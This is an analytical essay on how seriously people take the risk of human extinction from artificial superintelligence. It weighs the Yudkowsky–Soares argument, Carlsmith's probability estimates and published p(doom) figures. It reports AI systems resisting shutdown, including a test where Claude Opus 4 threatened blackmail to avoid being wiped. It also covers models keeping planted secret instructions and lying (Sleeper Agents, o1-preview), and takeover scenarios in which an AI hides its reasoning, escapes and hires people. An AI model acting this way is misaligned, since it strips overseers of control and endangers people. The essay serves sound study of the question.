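# Human extinction from artificial superintelligence: how seriously people take it and what they would give up to prevent it

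## What the claim says and how seriousness can be measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers and writers, including senior staff at companies trying to build ASI, believe it could kill every human being. Others doubt that it will ever exist, that it would be dangerous if it did, or that the people who warn about it fully mean what they say. The last doubt is about sincerity, which can be judged by what people sign, how they rank their worries, what they tell pollsters they would accept, and what they have given up.

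### Superintelligence, extinction and disempowerment

Writers define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, uses a more demanding definition on its page *Extinction from AI*, where superintelligence means a system that can beat any human, company or nation at any job. ControlAI infers that humans would most likely lose any contest with such a system, but this almost follows from the definition. A machine that outthinks every individual scientist might still lose to a government, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether it would.

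Scher and colleagues also distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come first. The distinction may matter less for safety than it seems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI need not exceed every human ability to become very dangerous and "just needs to surpass enough of them", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

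People who warn of human extinction generally mean it literally, as the death of every human being. Disempowerment is a different outcome, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Scher and colleagues also describe less severe catastrophes that they think humanity could probably survive: economic collapse after rapid automation, wars provoked by new weapons, engineered pathogens, and police states with total surveillance. They treat disempowerment as the likely route to extinction, since AIs in control might kill people to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. But disempowered humans might instead live on for a very long time, perhaps comfortably. The common phrase "existential risk" covers both extinction and disempowerment, so a reader who sees it in a headline can't tell which is meant.

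The worry is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions or trillions of numerical weights that determine a modern AI's behaviour. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal. They believe companies are not on track to solve alignment before building ASI, though they say they do not fully defend that belief in their paper.

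### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that AI could cause extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made it when he said of the fear that AI could destroy humanity, "I can't see any reason in principle why that couldn't happen," as quoted by ControlAI. This commits him to very little, because many things are possible in principle and people don't reorganize their lives or economies around most of them.

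A stronger claim is that extinction is likely enough to act on. How likely is enough depends on the action. A person who puts the chance at 1% might gladly fund more safety research and still reject a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues argue that 10% is plainly enough for a halt, because governments already demand strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison has force, but engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident from known machines with operating records, while the 10% for AI is expert judgement about a machine that no one has built. The comparison also leaves out the downsides of a halt, which Scher and colleagues concede include lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and financial markets, and some added risk of authoritarian rule.

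Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The claim is conditional and does not include a probability that anyone will build one, so someone who fully accepts it could still expect humanity to survive because of a ban or a long technical stall.

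Refuting the near-certainty would not by itself defeat the case for action, though critics often write as if it would. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, but they base their proposal for an international halt on the 10% figure. If they are right about what 10% justifies, a reader can think Yudkowsky and Soares badly overconfident and still support much the same policy.

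### From Good to September 2026

The idea entered the technical literature as a hope. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction" of a machine far beyond any human intellect. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work would design a better machine, which would design a better one again. This "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

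In a 1998 autobiographical fragment quoted by the New Statesman (2023), Good suspected that the word "survival" in his old sentence should be replaced by "extinction". Writing about himself in the third person, he said "He thinks we are lemmings", and reasoned that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry academic standing with *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and found it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credits Bostrom less with new ideas than with applying the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the fringes of academia. His supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides, and Elon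 Musk promoted it on Twitter.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, by the count in AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a preamble, the Center explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared the concern. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

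The statement's brevity made this breadth of agreement possible, but it also limits what anyone can infer from a signature. The sentence contains no probability, no date and no mention of superintelligence. It also contains no request that anyone stop doing anything, so Sam Altman could sign it and go on running OpenAI without contradiction. A statement from late 2025 was more specific. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely.

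The argument reached a much wider public in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. That post drew more than 10 million views, according to a BBC figure cited in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Hubinger then added that current models pose low risk and that he fears a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

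Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock-market listings. Coxon had already denied this, claiming that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Public statements may therefore overstate what insiders believe, as Hall suggests, or understate it, as Coxon claims, and collecting more of them will not settle which.

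### What a p(doom) has to specify

People in these debates often give a single number, p(doom), which is their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as slang among people who discussed AI risk online, and some of the sharpest complaints about it come from the same group. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things the number might mean, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. Two people may agree on one of these probabilities and disagree on another.

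A p(doom) figure is only useful if it specifies the outcome. A commenter on King's essay imagined Alice giving a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob giving 5%, meaning death. Bob in fact thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but considers it a worthwhile trade-off. They disagree about whether disempowerment would be tolerable, though their figures look like conflicting forecasts. In *Taboo P(doom)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant observes that two people can also give the same number while one expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which no one dies.

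Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has broken his own view into parts, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover (part of the 20%) | 11% |
| Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 46% |

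Someone quoting "Christiano's p(doom)" can choose from four figures, ranging from 11% to 46%. None of them is a probability of extinction, because "most humans" does not mean all humans.

A figure also needs a time span and a statement of its conditions. Leave aside any extinction that lesser AI might cause, and the chance of extinction within ten years is a product:

P(extinction within ten years) = P(ASI within ten years) × P(extinction within ten years, given ASI within ten years)

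Suppose one forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in that time and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does, while another thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both report a 9% chance of extinction, but they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive, how dangerous it would be and what to do about it. The first has reason to want it never built, while the second might put more trust in careful engineering. The estimate also depends on whether a forecaster expects people to prevent the disaster. She may report a low number because she expects governments to take the danger seriously and step in.

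By these standards, Hubinger's estimate is better specified than most. He named the outcome (AI kills all humans) and the time span (the next decade). He did not make the estimate conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it accounts for the chance that nobody does. The estimate is his own and not Anthropic's, as NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* pointed out. His colleague Samuel Marks described a broader outcome, writing that the technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, but gave no probability. Coxon gave a date but no probability. Such distinctions are quickly lost in retelling. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's time span correctly, but the summary above it attributes the estimate to "researchers" and changes "within the next decade" to "this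 decade", which on the usual reading shortens the span from ten years to a little over three.

### Four measures of seriousness

Even a well-specified probability is only something a person has said. King complains that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show membership among people worried about AI, and a number given for that reason is poor evidence of what the person would do. Four kinds of evidence are available, and they differ in how much a person gives up to supply them.

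Agreeing with a statement requires giving up almost nothing, whether the person is a scientist signing the one-sentence 2023 statement or a poll respondent ticking "somewhat concerned". Ranking the issue above others requires a little more, because the person has to place other issues lower. Pollsters call an issue's place in that ranking its salience. The 2023 statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so its signatories didn't have to say which of the three should get the money. A person can agree with all of it and still vote based on another issue, such as rents.

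Saying that one would accept a loss goes further. The respondent might agree to higher taxes or slower medical progress in exchange for a lower chance of extinction, but does not have to give anything up. Actually bearing a loss, as Coxon did when he gave up his salary by resigning, is the evidence that demands the most of a person.

Economists distinguish the last two as stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they would choose or pay, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices show they will give up. If a shopper tells an interviewer that he would pay a dollar more for eggs from free-range hens but then buys the cheapest box, his answer is his stated preference and his purchase is his revealed one.

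He did not necessarily lie. He may have been short of money that week, distrusted the label, or decided that one box of eggs makes no difference to any hen. The last possibility makes it especially hard to judge how seriously people take extinction, because hardly anyone can lower that risk much alone. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the stakes and carry on because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". An employee who reasons this way will stay in her job, but so will a colleague who thinks the worry is absurd. Refusing to make a sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than making one is of belief.

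## The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that extinction would begin with humans losing control of a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard this loss of control as the default outcome rather than an unlucky accident.

The argument has five premises. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so developers do not choose the systems' goals directly. Training yields goals that match the intended ones only in familiar conditions. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A system far more capable than people would win the conflict that follows. People could not correct their first failure, because they would no longer be in charge. The argument as stated depends on all five premises, so refuting any one of them is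 enough to defeat it, and anyone who is nearly certain of the conclusion on this basis must be nearly certain of each premise.

*The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put on its website in February 2025, makes the same case more briefly. MIRI, whose president is Soares, wrote it independently of the book. In *The Problem*, a system has a "goal" if it persistently acts on the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, since it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. The argument does not require an AI to have feelings or to be conscious.

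### Developers train AI systems and do not write their goals

To train a language model, engineers start with a network of random weights, have it predict the next piece of a text, and measure the error. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network predicts well. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* stresses that such systems run as code but are unlike traditional handcrafted software. Geoffrey Hinton, in an interview that MIRI quotes, compared the engineers' work to designing the principle of evolution. They devise the learning rule, and the rule and the data together produce a network whose workings they don't really understand.

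Few people in the field dispute any of this, but developers may still be able to control what they get. Breeders made dogs obedient without knowing any genetics. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar point about the popular comparison between humans facing superintelligence and chimpanzees facing humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Carlsmith finds it plausible that developers could make a lot of progress by selecting strongly against any power-seeking they observe during training.

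In the main technique for steering current models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that raters would like. This already encourages flattery, and MIRI argues that it will break down once an AI proposes plans that its raters aren't clever enough to judge. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that its techniques relied on humans' ability to supervise AI and would not scale to superintelligence. MIRI compares a model trained this way to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer because of the consequences, but still doesn't care whether the trainer lives.

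### Goals that match only in familiar conditions

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. It gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing selection shaped humans would not have let anyone predict ice cream or sex with contraception. Likewise, knowing how a company trained an AI tells you little about what the AI will pursue once it is far more powerful. Hanson's title suggests one complaint, that reasoning like this counts against any future in which minds change, including one run by our own descendants.

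MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means picking the right goal, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental. Developers cannot yet give a system the goal they choose, whereas stories about careless wishes assume that the wish will be granted.

But no human ancestor read a description of genetic fitness, whereas language models learn from a vast record of what people value. Quintin Pope, one of Yudkowsky's critics, develops this objection, according to a comment under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky thinks that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so an AI will probably fall outside it. Pope expects AI systems to occupy only a small part too, and one near ours, because they learn from human writing through processes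 that look fairly similar to human learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. On their web page *If AIs are trained on human data*, they agree that such training gives an AI more reason to value what people value, but say "this doesn't help much." They compare the task to getting *Hamlet* from monkeys at typewriters. Asking for only the first act and correcting the typing errors would improve the odds astronomically, but the odds would still be hopeless. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that people wince at one another's injuries because our ancestors predicted their rivals by using their own brains as a model of other brains. On this view, kindness came from a particular history that no AI shares, and an AI could describe kindness perfectly without being moved by it.

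The typewriter comparison illustrates this reply more than it supports it, because it assumes that the target is astronomically small compared with the range of minds that training might produce, which Pope denies. Carlsmith questions whether the target has to be human-like. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he points out that image-recognition models make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for practical use, including on images unlike those in their training. An AI with alien motives might likewise be safe enough. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shares their alarm at having to rely on it.

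### Instrumental convergence

Strange goals become dangerous when a system actively pursues them, because of a tendency that Bostrom called instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes his definition, that sufficiently intelligent agents with "any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediary goals".

Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would yield more digits, so it has a reason to acquire computers. If someone switches it off the digits stop, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone retrains it to do something else the digits stop as well, so it has a reason to resist retraining. Put "cure cancer" in place of pi and all of these reasons survive. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign group's guide, lists the same sub-goals: resources,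 survival and preserving one's goals. For shutdown, the claim is that for nearly any goal G,

P(G achieved | system keeps running) > P(G achieved | system shut down)

This holds even if the system doesn't fear death. Greater intelligence also wouldn't necessarily give it better goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but it won't try to win or to relieve poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

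The inequality is hard to deny, but how far a system would act on it depends on what sort of goal it has. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" is vague. Economic pressure may favour systems that are goal-directed in one sense, while the argument depends on systems with a zealous drive to control the universe. An AI that books a flight, for example, has a goal, but seizing the airline would be a poor way to achieve it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), says only that dangerous power-seeking is likely "under certain assumptions". Others have offered mathematical theorems as proof of a tendency to seek power, but Thorstad disputes this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

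MIRI replies that solving a long problem in a world full of surprises is essentially the same as pursuing a goal tenaciously. Companies want AI that can finish large engineering projects, and a system that stops at the first obstacle can't do that. This seems right about persistence during a task, but it doesn't establish that the persistence has no limits or that it extends to resisting the people who set the task. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a perfect butler, who plans shrewdly on his employer's behalf and still defers to him. Soares doubts that anyone could build such a butler in time, because making a system "deferential all the way down" would take a mastery of its internals that nobody is close to having. So the two men disagree less about instrumental convergence than about the previous premise, whether training can instil deference.

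### Whether the more capable side would win

MIRI imagines superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Every week they would do about 192 years of thinking. MIRI expects them to defeat humanity because they would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

The book includes a story of how this might happen, which The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (September 2025) retells. An AI called Sable hides its reasoning from its engineers and escapes. It uses cults and organized crime to get people to serve it, and pays for a remote laboratory with money from a man it has manipulated through gambling wins. In the end, its machines copy themselves until their heat boils the oceans.

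Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that this is "crap". He says he has built more robots than anyone else and "we can do pathetically little with them", so a person chased by a killer robot could shut the door. He adds that deploying robots takes far longer than people imagine, as it did with self-driving cars, so there would be time to stop a malevolent AI. Carlsmith makes a milder version of the point: some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and the world's infrastructure suits humans. Even MIRI concedes that thinking faster does not speed everything up equally, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter.

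An AI without robots could still hire people. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, observes that anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and pay strangers to carry out physical tasks. Brooks's closed door would stop a robot but not a person whom the AI had hired. Soares also believes that thought is the main bottleneck on the most dangerous technologies, particularly molecular machines, so a good enough thinker would need little else. Carlsmith is less sure, since early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved by stages. He finds it harder to tell a takeover story in which the AI has only persuasion, money and conventional weapons, without advanced biology, molecular machines or unlimited hacking. The lack of a body therefore seems likely to delay an AI for an unknown length of time. A long delay would matter a great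 deal, because it would give people time to notice.

Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* raises the question of whether many AI systems with different goals could balance one another out. There is a decent argument from instrumental convergence that they could. If one system tried to seize everything, it would threaten the goals of all the others, which would then have reason to stop it. PauseAI asserts that a single rogue AI is enough, but this is true only if the rogue outmatches its rivals.

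Carlsmith's better answer is that systems with fairly different objectives might coordinate against humans. Even if they didn't, a balance of power protects those who hold the power. Great powers have often kept the peace among themselves by dividing up a weaker country. Competition among AIs would save people only if some of the strong AIs were on humanity's side, which would require someone to have aligned them already. Carlsmith also considers compromises in which humans share power with AIs they can't remove. He calls this situation dire and doubts that it would last.

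### Whether people would get a second attempt

Engineers make most technologies safe by letting them fail and fixing what broke. MIRI accepts that this works on current AI, but argues that the decisive test comes when a system first has a real option of taking over, and that no earlier test can reproduce those conditions. An employer would learn nothing about whether a job candidate abuses power by watching him wield it in a board game while he knows he is being watched. Similarly, a system that meant to seize control later would have good reason to behave well now. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists "situational awareness" as a precondition for this, meaning that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

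Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single decisive moment. He wrote in reply to Soares that there will be no "big red deploy button", because companies will release systems into limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw them. In his own report, he finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, that people will contain the damage, and that recalls, laws and treaties will follow. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and people have largely left human cloning alone for ethical reasons.

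The strength of this argument depends heavily on how quickly AI surpasses humans. MIRI claims that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon becomes vastly better at it than any human. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against a professional to never losing one. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Problem* suggested the weaker claim that human professionals can no longer compete within "a handful of years", and another participant objected that this change would substantially complicate the argument for takeover. It surely would, because several years of working alongside AIs of roughly human ability would give researchers both systems to study and capable help in studying them.

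Soares doubts that the world would use the time. He thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so development may pass through that range without a warning. If a warning does come, he expects governments to waste it. Covid-19 cost some ten trillion dollars and was a warning about pandemics, but he predicted that the world would still not stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling. But he believes that if an AI killed 50 million people and was stopped only by turning off the whole internet, bans and even threats of war would follow. Soares agreed, but thought that case was too specific to expect.

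Gradual development therefore helps only if the failures are visible and people respond to them. If an AI behaved well for years because it was not yet strong enough to do otherwise, the failures would not be visible, however slowly its abilities grew.

### Why the prediction is death and not neglect

Soares doesn't expect a superintelligence that cared nothing for people to ignore them the way people ignore most insects. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. It could take the air, water, sunlight and land that people need to live, it could kill humans because they are rivals, or its machines could multiply so fast that their waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months.

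Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a superintelligence could take the energy in living things as well as the sun's, so it would not spare us just because the sun holds far more. He thinks living things contain more energy than the AI would use to collect it, which would make collecting it worthwhile. He adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, and the first would have reason to prevent that.

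Another reason for hope is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that a country that is better at making everything still gains by trading with a weaker neighbour. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates the law with two imaginary countries, each of which needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

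The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone. It leaves out a third option, in which one country takes the other's land and puts faster workers on it. MIRI gives the example of horses. After the car arrived, owners did not go on trading with their horses, and they sent many of the surplus animals to be made into glue. I think most economists would agree that the economic argument fails wherever the stronger party can easily seize what it wants.

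A little kindness in a superintelligence would protect humanity more firmly than trade, since it would have to give up very little to spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a few human-like drives do not add up to an outcome humans would like. Such an AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, as a conservationist might edit the malaria out of a rainforest. That would be horrible but not extinction, so their reply allows an exception to the book's title. A commenter on Soares's essay questioned how much an AI would gain by killing people, and put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. The claim that everyone would die depends most on this last step, that an AI would not spare people. If it fails, the rest of the argument still ends in disempowerment.

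### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy puts a number on each step of its argument, which the book does not do. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true. Soares later gave his own offhand estimates for the same steps, to the nearest 5%.

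| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
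| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying the column:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Most of the gap between the two men lies in the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%, the difficulty of building safe systems and the growth from serious damage to total disempowerment. Replace only those two with Soares's figures and the product rises more than fivefold:

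0.65 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.275

A reader who accepts everything else in Carlsmith's column can therefore arrive at 5% or 27%, depending on two judgements that nobody can check yet. Carlsmith reported that his own low and high figures for the steps gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Doubling either of the 40% figures would be enough to raise it that far.

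His total also includes outcomes other than extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and his last two steps would still hold if people survived but lost power.

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, and *n* such steps multiply to 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he adds that people do not revise their view of the world enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true, and that they overlook other routes to the same end. Soares noticed the fallacy in his own estimates. A three-step version of Carlsmith's argument gave him 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or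 77%, eight points above his six-step answer.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. His three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% and again comes to about 5%, but he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version, so the match is weak evidence. He also replied, in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true. Kaufman defends the method from experience, saying that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

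Soares's remedy is to split up survival too. If humanity needs twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which listing many alternative routes to an event makes it look too likely. Multiplying the probabilities therefore doesn't seem to settle much, because the result depends on whether disaster or survival requires many things to go a certain way, which is what the five premises were about.

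### What the behaviour of recent models shows

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence and isn't. Some evidence does exist, but much more of it bears on some of the argument's premises than on others.

In a 2025 test that The Spectator describes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that its operators were about to wipe it. It also had access to e-mails suggesting that an executive was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the wipe. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will act to stay in operation, as Claude did. But the testers had planted the e-mails, and the model may have been imitating the many stories it had read about machines resisting shutdown. That explanation is not very reassuring, because if models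 do absorb their motives from human writing, as Pope's objection holds, they can learn to blackmail as well as to be kind.

Tests of deception bear on whether people would see a failure coming. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions during training kept them secret through later evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview that September. Anthropic's researchers planted the secret instructions deliberately, so their experiment shows that a bad aim can survive testing, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. MIRI warns that the model's incompetence shouldn't reassure people, since the first systems to try anything are usually poor at it.

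If an AI agent misbehaved during ordinary work, that would be better evidence than any of these tests that training fails in unfamiliar conditions, because nobody would have staged it. The same episode could also support Carlsmith's hopes about correction if the developer noticed quickly and changed its practices. Neither the tests nor such an episode would provide much evidence about whether a superintelligence would win a conflict or leave survivors, because people could still switch off every system observed so far.

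## How likely public writers think extinction is, and why they differ

People who know the field well publish very different odds because the evidence for the five premises leaves so much to judgement. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he would put the danger "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow".

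### The published figures

Most of these figures reach the public second-hand, and many are quoted without their original date or time span. Hubinger's figure comes from his own post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's usual range and a remark that Dario Amodei made in 2025. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives figures for Paul Christiano and for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

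| Person | Stated chance | Outcome | Time span | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "p(doom)", not specified | Not given | Not given | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | No percentage; the "expected outcome" | Human extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Not given | 2025 | MIRI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Not given | Not given | Alexander |
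| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom", not specified | Shortly after AI reaches human level | Not given | Alexander |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "p(doom)", not specified | Not given | Not given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given | Not given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Not given | MIRI |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilization | Not given | Not given | ControlAI |
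| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 2025 | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | September 2026 | Axios |
| Yann LeCun | No percentage; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", not specified | Not given | Not given | Axios |
| Jerry Kaplan | No percentage; on a par with aliens landing tomorrow | AI wipes out humanity | Not given | 2026 | Mounk |

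Only Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's 10% specify both the end of humanity and a number of years. Hubinger's estimate is "more than 10%" over ten years, while Hinton's covers twenty. If Hubinger expected the same risk in the following decade, 10% would grow to 1 − 0.9² = 19% over twenty years, about twice Hinton's estimate. Hubinger's actual estimate could also be much higher, because "more than 10%" would be true even if he believed 60%.

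Hinton has given several other estimates. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity "between 10% and 50%", and MIRI quotes an April 2024 session in which he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun also calls any such estimate a wild guess. Since both men think the numbers are worth little, something else must explain why they disagree about the danger.

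Amodei's figures cover catastrophes other than extinction. ControlAI prints his 10 to 25% on a page about extinction, but he was giving the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which would include a war or an engineered plague that left billions alive. LeCun's comparison is also imprecise, because it depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. The table omits Yoshua Bengio because his best-known warnings contain no percentage. Alexander reports that Bengio turned to activism in 2023 and warned that AI could have a "catastrophic impact".

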